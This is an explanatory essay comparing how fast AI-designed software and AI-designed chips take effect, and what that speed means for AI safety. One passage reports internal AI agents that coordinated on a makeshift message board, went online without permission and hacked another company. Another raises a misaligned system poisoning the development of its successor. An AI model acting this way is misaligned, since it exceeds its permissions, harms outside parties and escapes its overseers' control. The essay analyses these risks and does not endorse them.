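# Why AI-designed software may matter more for safety than AI-designed hardware

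## What does the argument say, and what does it compare?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software and help engineers design computer chips. Better software and better chips each make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run, so people who study the risks of AI have asked which deserves attention first. One common answer is software. A finished change to a program can go into use within hours or weeks on existing machines, while a finished chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chip and someone has installed it in a data centre. People will therefore have less time to catch a dangerous AI-produced design if it is software.

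AI-designed hardware here means computer chips for which AI systems produced at least part of the architecture, circuits or layout. AI-designed software means code, training methods and other non-hardware improvements that AI systems produced entirely or mostly. The hardware definition requires less AI involvement because AI has taken over less of the work of chip design. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, but describe it as only "aiding" chip design.

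### Two meanings of "AI-designed software"

Software covers two things that carry different dangers. One is ordinary programs, such as payroll systems, web browsers and water pump controllers. When an AI system writes a program like this, the danger is in the program itself, and any security hole is copied along with it. Writing the program doesn't make the AI system more capable.

The other is an improvement to AI itself. For Chan and colleagues, software advances include any gains in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research and development (R&D), such as cheaper training, better artificial training data and even better research management. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, has a similar list and adds post-training, the further training of an existing model. The danger from such improvements lies in what the changed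 AI system can now do.

Ordinary software and improvements to AI overlap. For example, a "scaffold" is ordinary code wrapped around an AI model to give it tools and instructions, and a better scaffold can make the model more capable the same day. Most writing on the speed of AI progress is about improvements to AI, but much of the reasoning about speed also applies to other software, such as browsers and payroll systems.

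Deployment risk is the chance of harm from putting a system into use, which often happens well before a public release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model. It matters here because, as Chan and colleagues point out, companies first use the systems that automate AI research internally, where outsiders may see nothing. In an example they give of how this can go wrong, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on their own) to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

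### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which an output returns as an input. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound, and the speaker plays it back louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and it varies enormously in AI.

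Forethought separates three loops through which AI could improve AI. A bakery gives a rough everyday picture of each.

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the better AI that results improves them again. The central case is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI companies. In the bakery this is a better recipe, which the bakers can use in the same ovens tomorrow morning.
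- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then turns out better chips. The bakery has designed a better oven, and must wait for somebody to build it.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which in the full version includes mining the raw materials and building the factories. The bakery is now putting up a works to make ovens.

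The picture is incomplete in one respect: better bread doesn't make for cleverer bakers, whereas better AI does make for better AI researchers.

AI-designed hardware, as defined above, belongs to the chip technology loop. The production loop concerns how many chips are made, whoever designed them. So the comparison between software and hardware is mainly between the software loop and the chip technology loop, both of which consist largely of work done at a computer.

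### The premises, and what would refute them

The argument for putting software first has five steps.

1. A software change reaches use sooner after it is finished than a hardware change does.
2. AI takes over software work earlier than chip work, because software work is digital and computers can test the results automatically.
3. Developers can copy a software change to all the chips already installed, at almost no cost.
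4. A software change passes fewer physical checkpoints on its way into use.
5. People therefore have less time to notice a danger in AI-designed software and correct it.

The first four claims are about engineering and industry. The last is about safety, and someone could accept the first four and still dispute it.

Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and post-training much less, while the two chip loops take many months to years. Ord gives a wider range, from seconds to redesign a scaffold, to months to improve a model's main training run, to decades to replace the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips. The premise would be much weaker if the quick changes turned out to be unimportant, and Ord gives a reason to suspect that they are. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably make some gains and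 then stall, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI good at research. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. If the record showed that dangerous jumps in capability nearly always came from long training runs on newly built data centres, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

The case for software research being automated earlier than chip design rests on differences in feedback and know-how, since Forethought classes both as virtual work. AI companies can generate their own training data for software work and observe their own staff doing it. Chip expertise passes from master to apprentice at other firms, the tasks are more varied, and hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. The premise would be refuted if AI systems could do chip research unaided as early as software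 research, or if some software research could still be done only by people. There are signs of the second, since Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model of September 2026, failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. But the argument could still hold without this premise. Forethought argues that even if AI took over both kinds of work on the same day, software would still pull ahead, because it would go through several rounds of improvement before the first new chips arrived.

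The ease of copying software matters because so many chips are already running. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. Once the software exists, many such systems can follow at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the resulting workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to a researcher's eight-hour day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

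Software is easy to copy, but running the copies takes computing power, and installed chips are already used for other work. A more serious problem for the premise is that some software improvements may need more or newer chips before they are worth having. For example, Chan and colleagues report that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a great deal of computing power and fairly small ones when it doesn't. If most important advances were like that, the pace of progress would depend on chips after all. A related objection is that researchers need computing power to find improvements in the first place. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections but concludes that it is unconvincing.

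Physical checkpoints are the steps a new chip must go through before it can be used. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States among the countries that continued progress in chip technology would depend on, so many firms and several governments would see some of what was going on, and some could delay it. A software loop could run inside one company, on chips it already owns. A chip factory's tests establish whether the chip works and have no bearing on what AI system will later run on it, so the physical steps help only by taking time and letting outsiders see what is happening. Rules could do the same for software, and one option that Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider is independent evaluation of AI systems before internal deployment. If such rules were in force and companies followed them, this premise would be much weaker.

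Chan and colleagues argue that a rapid acceleration would bring the risks of advanced AI sooner and leave less time to avoid them, especially where the defence is slower than the threat. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Purely digital products can be fixed quickly as well as released quickly. A company can often withdraw a faulty program through the same channel that delivered it, whereas a flaw in the circuits of a million chips stays there. The final premise would be weaker, at least for ordinary programs, if evidence showed that people (or their AI tools) had sped up finding and repairing faults in AI-written software as much as AI had sped up writing it. The premise is harder to reject for improvements to AI, because withdrawal may come too late. A misaligned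 system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might already have helped to build its successor, and Chan and colleagues worry that it could "poison" that successor's development.

### From Good's machine to the software-first view

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

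Good did not distinguish between software and hardware, and if anything he emphasized hardware. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need vast artificial neural circuitry, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. He also thought a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

Some later versions of the argument relied directly on faster chips. Ord describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It starts from Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every couple of years, and supposes that AI systems do the research that keeps the trend going. Each doubling then makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so computing speed in the model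 becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

Manufacturing is the obvious obstacle to growth of Solomonoff's kind, which requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Ord observes that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. The philosopher David Thorstad adds the difficulty of finding new ideas. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites economists' finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research.

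One version of the argument avoids the limits of chip manufacturing by supposing that the chips already exist. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk with Carl Shulman on a "software-limited singularity", in which only the software is missing. They argued that an early explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. That fits the idea of an overhang, since more hardware accumulates the longer the software takes to arrive. Forethought's version is bolder and allows that software improvements alone might sustain accelerating progress. Thorstad's other point still applies, because good ideas may get harder to find in software too. We would need measurements to tell whether this happens fast enough to stop the acceleration.

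Chan and colleagues brought the software-first view to a wide audience in September 2026. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They give two reasons for attending to software in the near term. First, AI systems appear to be improving rapidly at AI R&D, and so at producing software advances. Second, developers can put an improved system back to work on research "almost immediately", whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. That speed applies once a system is finished, and the article notes that a training run can take three months or more.

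The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are closer to one school of thought than to several independent findings. Tom Davidson of Forethought is one of the 22 authors, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours relies on his estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

### A ranking of two concerns

AI-designed chips still pose a risk, even if AI-designed software matters more. Chan and colleagues themselves say that AI-driven improvements in hardware could make an intelligence explosion more likely still. The software and hardware feedback loops also interact. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research sectors that feed one another. In their simulation, full automation of software research needs only 5% automation elsewhere to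 produce runaway growth within six years.

80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the hardware loop stronger than the evidence for the software one. It sorts the people who have thought most about the subject into two camps. One expects better algorithms to drive an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and fears a sudden loss of control or concentration of power. The other expects an explosion driven mainly by chips and robots over 5 to 20 years, and worries more that people will gradually lose their influence. Someone in the second camp can accept that software advances faster than chips and still think hardware will matter more in the end.

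## How long does a new chip take to reach use, and which steps can AI shorten?

A high-end AI chip usually takes two and a half to three years to go from first concept to use in a data centre. Design takes a year and a half to two years of that. It is done on computers, and AI has started to shorten it. Making, testing and installing the chip takes the remaining year or so, which AI can shorten much less.

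Much of the evidence comes from one chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced in June 2026. It is a processor for inference, which means running finished AI models rather than training new ones. OpenAI said the design took only nine months and that its own models helped. Jalapeño's dates are unusually public, so readers can follow a modern AI chip through nearly every stage.

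### From concept to tape-out

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how much arithmetic the chip should do, how much memory should sit beside it and how data will travel between the parts. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's design work to mid-2024, when the company was hiring its first chip engineers. OpenAI's own timeline, reported from an August conference in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), begins with an architecture concept in late 2024. The stage lasted somewhere between three and seven months, depending on whether hiring counts.

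Next, engineers describe the circuits in code, usually register-transfer level (RTL) code. It sets out how data moves between the chip's small internal stores on each tick of its clock. RTL code looks a lot like ordinary software, so language models are well suited to writing it. Another program then converts the RTL code into logic gates.

Verification is the search for mistakes in that description. Engineers simulate the design, feed it test cases and sometimes prove mathematically that part of it behaves as intended. Most of this work overlaps with writing the RTL. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people by a maker of chip design software, found that verification takes roughly half of project time, or about nine months of an 18-month project, and that most projects run late.

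In physical layout, engineers and their tools choose where each block sits and where the wires run, then adjust both until every signal arrives within one clock cycle. The result is a file that describes the gates and wires as shapes on each layer of the chip. Sending that file to the factory is called tape-out.

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch at 1.5 to 2 years. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the analyst firm Futurum, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip, because architecture, RTL, verification and layout each take several months. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, according to Peddie's *OpenAI's Jalapeño* (2026).

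### From the factory to the data centre

The factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Other machines cut up the wafer and mount each piece in a package with its memory. Technicians test the packages, then the design team switches the chip on for the first time to find out what works.

According to OpenAI's timeline, its Jalapeño chip taped out in November 2025 and was running Codex, OpenAI's coding system, in early 2026. So fabrication, packaging, testing and first power-on took about three months in total, give or take one or two.

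A chip still needs months of work after the first samples run correctly. In June 2026, OpenAI had engineering samples running in the lab at their intended speed and power (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) listed the remaining work, including production qualification (checking that the chip is fit to make and run in quantity), more mature software and preparations for operating at scale. The company planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, which would be about 13 months after tape-out.

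Nvidia's rival chip, Rubin, went through the same steps somewhat faster, in about ten months. Peddie reports that Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that systems built on it were starting to ship. Nvidia had already made many generations of AI chips, while Jalapeño was OpenAI's first. Two chips are a small sample, but they suggest that 10 to 13 months is a reasonable range for the physical part of the process.

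| Stage | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 7 months | Jalapeño, with or without hiring |
| RTL, verification and layout | 9 months | Jalapeño |
| Concept to tape-out, usual case | 18 to 24 months | Tom's Hardware; Futurum |
| Fabrication, packaging, testing and first power-on | About 3 months | Jalapeño |
| Qualification, first production and first installation | Most of a year | Jalapeño, as planned |
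| Tape-out to first shipments | About 10 months | Nvidia's Rubin |
| Growth to large volume | At least another year | Jalapeño, as forecast by Peddie |

### Why a late mistake costs months

The range of 10 to 13 months leaves little room for serious design errors. If the team finds one after tape-out, it may be able to work around it in software. Otherwise it has to correct the design, send a new file to the factory and wait for new wafers, packaging and tests. Engineers call this a respin. The chapter *What the Architect Owns* in the textbook Architecture 2.0 says a respin costs millions of dollars and adds months to the schedule. The delay is probably that long because a respin repeats manufacturing and packaging, which took about three months for Jalapeño, and the team also needs time to find the fault.

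Chips usually go through several versions before production. In Siemens EDA's survey, the share of chip projects with first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to go into production, fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. People working on processors and AI accelerators were heavily represented, so the figure describes complicated chips better than simple ones. The company recruited respondents in the same way in both years, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the fall.

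Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) attributes respins to several causes. Logic errors still matter a great deal, but firmware (the low-level software built into a chip), safety and security have become more visible sources. Chips are also getting harder to check. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* reports that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed for each new chip grows by about a quarter every year, so some of what AI contributes only offsets that growth.

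Respins also complicate the division between a digital half that AI can speed up and a physical half that it can't. An AI system that caught more errors before tape-out would shorten the physical half too, by removing entire fabrication runs. This may be the most valuable thing AI could do for chip schedules, but so far the industry's results are getting worse. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), which draws on the same survey as the 5% figure, found that 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning in verification beyond the pilot stage. That does not show that AI made the results worse, since the chips also became harder to verify. Only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across the whole verification process, and the main obstacles were fitting it into existing tools, finding good data and trusting the results.

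### What AI does at each stage

Layout is the step where AI has the longest history. In 2021 Google researchers published a method, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks. They reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours, and Google later used it for its own AI chips. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results in 2023 and found that older methods often did at least as well. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had skipped the method's pre-training and given it too little computing power. Google's manufactured chips show that AlphaChip's layouts work, but they don't settle whether it beats the alternatives, because there is no conventional layout of the same blocks to compare them with.

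Other uses in layout have attracted less argument. Nvidia uses AI to prepare its standard cells, the small reusable circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told Communications of the ACM that preparing a set once took a team of eight to ten people weeks or months, and that Nvidia now does it overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU). Synopsys, a leading seller of chip design software, has a tool called DSO.ai that searches through design options. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, customers have used it on more than 100 designs that went to production, and Synopsys reports productivity gains of more than three times and power savings of up to 25%. The number of production designs is good evidence that the tool is useful, but the productivity and power figures are a vendor's best cases. Borivoje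 Nikolić, a Berkeley professor, told Tom's Hardware that the work still takes a lot of human guidance.

Language models have since helped design the circuits themselves. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], a Chinese news site, 2026) gives details from a technical report that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, when that model was already fairly old. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models made the chip's vector unit about 13% smaller and its matrix unit about 10% smaller, and tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. These are the strongest results for AI-designed hardware so far because the circuits exist and work, though the models improved parts of a chip whose overall plan came from people.

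The same report covers a project with AMD, which makes processors and GPUs. Models rewrote RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, blocks that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. A combined measure of power, performance and area improved by up to 14%, the best result among several blocks. OpenAI says the work took under five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is holding others for later versions.

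Agents take over the most tedious work in verification and debugging. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has described his engineers starting hundreds of agents to run overnight. The agents check the design, read the logs, look for the cause of each failure and adjust the settings before trying again. Futurum quotes Ho as saying that this is "a lot less straightforward" than having an agent write software. ServeTheHome reports that, as a result of this work, OpenAI could make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL.

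Several groups have gone further and given AI the whole design job. James's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* describes Design Conductor, an agent from the startup Verkor. In 12 hours it turned the specification into a finished layout file for a processor using RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands. Nobody had manufactured the processor. OpenAI has also had its models design a RISC-V core from a specification. R&D World's *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* covers a bolder commercial claim. People can buy and measure the Jetson, but a company can make this sort of comparison from a simulation of its own chip, and a good simulated score doesn't show whether the manufactured chip will work. One project in twenty gets the chip right the first time it is manufactured, so a design that nobody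 has made is best treated as a forecast.

The established vendors promise less than the startups. Synopsys' *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows* describes a plan for its AgentEngineer products to progress over a few years from carrying out and coordinating individual tasks, to learning, and finally to making decisions on their own. Its main rivals, Cadence and Siemens EDA, are also developing agents, and the startup Cognichip is building an AI model specifically for chip design. All of these companies have a product to sell, so manufactured chips will be better evidence of what the products can do than the companies' announcements.

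AI's progress in chip design partly supports the doubt that AI will automate software research well before chip research. AI already does useful work at every digital stage of chip design, and some of its circuits beat those of specialists. But it hasn't yet taken a competitive AI chip from specification to working silicon without people in charge.

### Where Jalapeño's nine months begin and end

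The nine months in OpenAI's June announcement run from initial design to manufacturing tape-out, as the main text states. The summary line at the top wrongly gives them as the time from design "to production". Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and OpenAI was still qualifying it for production nine months later.

The comparison also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's engineers told the Hot Chips audience that they counted their nine months from the first RTL, which leaves out the architecture stage. The 18 to 24 months that Futurum gives as the fast end of normal runs from concept. Jalapeño took about a year to reach tape-out from its own concept in late 2024, or about 16 months from the first hiring. The saving against normal practice is therefore between two and twelve months. Comparing nine months directly with 18 to 24 would overstate it as nine to fifteen.

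OpenAI has not said how much of the time saved was due to AI. It credits the combination of close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and the use of its models on parts of the design. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom supplied specialist knowledge, and Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom saves time by reusing its own circuits from one customer's chip to the next. Futurum thinks that the schedule depended on all of these, including packaging methods that Broadcom had spent a decade developing, and that other companies couldn't easily repeat it.

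OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the extent to which the models had shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. The only number comes from an earlier comment. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* reports that the models cut the schedule by weeks. They found about twenty improvements that would have taken people another month, though the human experts already expected to get to many of them.

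AI probably saved more than a month in total, because that figure covers the search for smaller circuits and excludes the overnight debugging. But nothing published supports the idea that AI accounts for most of the saving. Futurum sensibly suggests checking whether OpenAI's second chip reaches tape-out faster than its first. Even a faster second chip would be a little hard to interpret, because the team would have more experience by then.

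### What faster design can and can't do

Suppose that design normally takes 18 months and that getting from tape-out to first use takes another 13 months, the time OpenAI plans for Jalapeño. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 1.8 months and the total falls from 31 months to 14.8, but even instant design would leave a total of 13 months.

In general, if design takes D months, AI speeds it up by a factor of s, and everything after tape-out takes M months, then the total time T is

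T = D/s + M

T can't fall below M, however large s becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The table also applies it to the longer design time and to Rubin's faster path from tape-out to shipping.

| Design time and time after tape-out | Normal design | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
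| 18 + 13 months | 31 | 22 | 14.8 | 13 |
| 24 + 13 months | 37 | 25 | 15.4 | 13 |
| 18 + 10 months | 28 | 19 | 11.8 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from the early gains in design speed. In the first row, doubling design speed saves nine months, going from twice as fast to ten times as fast saves another seven, and going from there to instant saves less than two. Jalapeño will have taken about 29 months from the first hiring to first deployment, assuming OpenAI meets its date. That is close to the normal total, even though the chip is famous for taking nine months.

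AI can still shorten part of the time after tape-out. Jalapeño was running software in early 2026, and much of the work since then has been digital, such as writing and improving its software and checking its performance on different models. AI can speed that up, and OpenAI says its models already helped to bring up the chip. The physical steps are harder to shorten. A factory has to make samples, and once the team trusts the design, the factory has to make the chips that will go into service. If each trip through fabrication and packaging takes about three months, as Jalapeño's first one did, two trips take six. A company could order production chips before it had finished testing the samples, but it would lose a lot of money if it then found a serious fault. A rough guess is that M could fall to six months plus installation with today's factories, and a single respin would add about three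 more.

Even that lower figure is long by software standards. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, so a developer could train two in succession while waiting for a new chip, even if AI had designed the chip in an afternoon. Over the 13 months planned for Jalapeño, the developer could train four.

New chips could still arrive often despite this delay, because companies don't wait for one chip before starting the next. OpenAI's second generation was already deep in development by August 2026, and a third was taking shape. If AI cut design to two months, a company with enough money could send a new chip to the factory every two months and, about a year later, start receiving one every two months. But each design would still be about a year old when its chip went into use, and designers need results from earlier chips to improve later ones. The engineers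 or AI systems designing the sixth chip would not yet have seen the first one running in a data centre. They would be relying on simulation for six generations in a row, in an industry where simulation misses something important in 19 projects out of 20.

Jalapeño also allows a direct comparison of the two timescales. Once the chip was working, OpenAI used Codex with its GPT-6 Astra model to adapt three AI models that were not in the original plan, and had them performing well within two months. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions written by human experts, though the speedup for a whole model would be smaller. These improvements needed no factory, and OpenAI could make them while the hardware was still going through qualification.

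### Limits on volume

The first chips installed from a new design add little to the world's computing power, because far more older chips are already in use. Factories must produce an AI-designed chip in very large numbers before it changes the total much, and a better design helps with production only indirectly.

Peddie reports that OpenAI's near-term goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts of installed capacity, with production growing through 2027. The package is rated at 700 watts, so 100 megawatts would power at most about 140,000 chips, and fewer in practice because cooling and networking also need electricity. According to Business Insider, OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom is for ten gigawatts of custom chips between 2026 and 2029. That is a hundred times as much power, enough for up to about 14 million chips with Jalapeño's power rating.

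Making those fourteen million chips would take at least 170,000 wafers from factories that other customers also want to use. Tom's Hardware estimates from photographs that Jalapeño's main piece of silicon measures about 840 square millimetres, close to the 858 that the most advanced printing machines can expose at once. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has the area of about 84 such pieces, but its curved edge and defects reduce the number of usable ones.

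Jalapeño appears to have six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor. ServeTheHome gives the total as 216 gibibytes per chip. Fourteen million chips would need more than 80 million stacks. An AI system that designs a better processor doesn't increase the supply of these stacks, though a design that needs less memory would reduce the demand for them.

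Futurum considers packaging the industry's choke point. Joining a large processor to its memory takes specialised production lines, and Jalapeño competes for those lines at TSMC with chips from Google, Meta and others. Futurum expects that packaging could hold back deployment more than design did.

The last limit is electricity, and finished chips can sit unused for lack of it. Peddie reports that getting a grid connection now takes longer than installing the hardware, so some data centre operators are building their own gas turbines and other generators on site.

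Scarce power does strengthen the case for better chips, because an operator who can't get more electricity can only get more computing by doing more with each watt. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's previous generation of systems. Shan and colleagues think Rubin is the fairer comparison, and Peddie puts Jalapeño and Rubin roughly level on total cost of ownership. An efficient design can also get more computing from a limited supply of wafers. OpenAI's models saved area in Jalapeño's circuits, which left room for more computing power. But these gains don't arrive until the chips are made, and the chips need the same factories and packaging lines as all the others.

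## How quickly does a software improvement take effect?

A company that runs a program on its own computers can finish a change in the morning and have it in use the same afternoon. Improvements to AI take longer when they involve training, and a completely new model takes three months or more. That is still short compared with the 10 to 13 months between sending a chip design to the factory and putting the first chips into service.

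### From writing to release

An engineer or AI agent fixing a slow step in a payroll program first edits a private copy of the code, so nothing changes for users yet. Automated tests then run the edited program on inputs with known answers, which may take minutes for a small program and hours for a large one. Next, a colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back. After approval, the author merges it into the project's main version.

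The last step is release, when the company builds a new copy of the program and installs it where people use it. Careful companies start with a small share of machines, watch for errors and then extend the change to the rest.

A software improvement can take effect within a day, though waiting for a human reviewer often makes it take longer. If a test fails, the programmer can edit the code and try again within minutes, whereas a chip team that finds an error after tape-out may need about three months to get new chips.

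Releasing an update takes longer when the company doesn't control the machines that run its software. A website's owner can change the site for everybody at once by updating the servers, whereas a browser update takes effect only as each user's computer installs it.

### Improvements to AI, from fastest to slowest

Improvements to AI go through much the same steps, and some also need a training run. The table ranks the improvements by how long they take to have an effect, counting from when the new code, data or training method is ready.

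| Improvement | Usual time lag | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or instructions around a model | Hours to days | Testing and release |
| Faster running code | Days to weeks | Checking that results are still correct, then gradual release |
| Post-training | Weeks | A short training run, then tests of the changed model |
| A newly trained model | Three months or more | The main training run, then post-training and tests |

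The bottom row has the best support because it uses the training times from Forethought and from Chan and colleagues. The other three rows are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

Changing a model's scaffold, the tools and instructions around it, does not change the model itself. Faster code for running the model does not make it more capable either, but it lets the same chips run more copies. Post-training and new training runs change the model's weights and therefore its behaviour, so the developer has more to test.

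Developers work on all four at once, so a model that took three months to train may get better tools the following week. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that anyone trying to speed up AI progress would start with the improvements that take effect soonest, especially post-training, and turn to slower ones as those ran out. The slower ones would include chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting.

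### Why a developer's own staff get it first

A developer can use its own software improvement as soon as it works. Before selling it, the company also has to write documentation, guard against misuse by strangers and find enough chips to serve its customers. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so a version that is too slow or expensive for the public can still be worth running internally. Staff can also tolerate more faults, because they know the team that built the system and can go back to the old version if the new one breaks.

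AI agents adopt an improvement even faster than people, who have to learn a new tool and may prefer the old one. An agent rereads its instructions for each task, so when a developer edits shared instructions, every agent that uses them works differently from its next task on.

The developer also has a strong reason to hurry, because an improvement that speeds up research helps its staff find the next one. Existing reporting rules don't cover this kind of internal use well.

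### AlphaEvolve: one system, two speeds

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that has improved both software and hardware, which allows an unusually fair comparison of the two. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with automatic tests, and builds on the versions that score best. It works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

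One result was a new rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A poor assignment can use up a machine's processor time while some of its memory sits unused, or the reverse. Google DeepMind reports that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

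AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip) that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is consistent with the kernel taking up about 5% of training time, because running 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of the kernel's time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve's automated experiments cut that to days.

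The hardware result was an edit to code in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. After checks confirmed that the circuit still worked, Google added the change to an "upcoming" Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip. By May 2025, the scheduling rule had been in use for a year, while the new circuit was not yet in use.

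A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on an AlphaEvolve circuit that had gone into the silicon of "next-generation TPUs". Google DeepMind hasn't said whether this is the circuit from 2025. If it is, that report came at least a year after Google accepted the edit.

The same AI system at Google found both the Borg scheduling rule and the circuit edit, and both were short pieces of text. The difference in delay came almost entirely from what had to happen after they were found. The case is weaker evidence of exactly how quickly software improvements take effect, because Google hasn't published how long it took to start using the scheduling rule after finding it. Google also chose which successes to announce.

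The gains that arrived quickly were also small. One per cent of a three-month training run is less than a day. AlphaEvolve was helping to train the models it runs on, so this was a feedback loop, but a weak one. Code that nobody has already optimised may have more room for improvement. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models.

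### The arithmetic of reach

A software change can improve the chips already installed, while a new chip helps only as people buy it. The delay for hardware is shorter than it may seem, because sales of AI chips are growing so fast that old chips soon become a minority. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

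Suppose the industry sells 1 unit of computing power in one nine-month period, then 2, then 4, then 8. The last period's 8 units slightly exceed the 7 sold in all the earlier periods together. If the pattern goes back far enough, the latest nine months account for half of everything ever sold. More generally, the share sold in the last m months is

share = 1 − 2^(−m/9)

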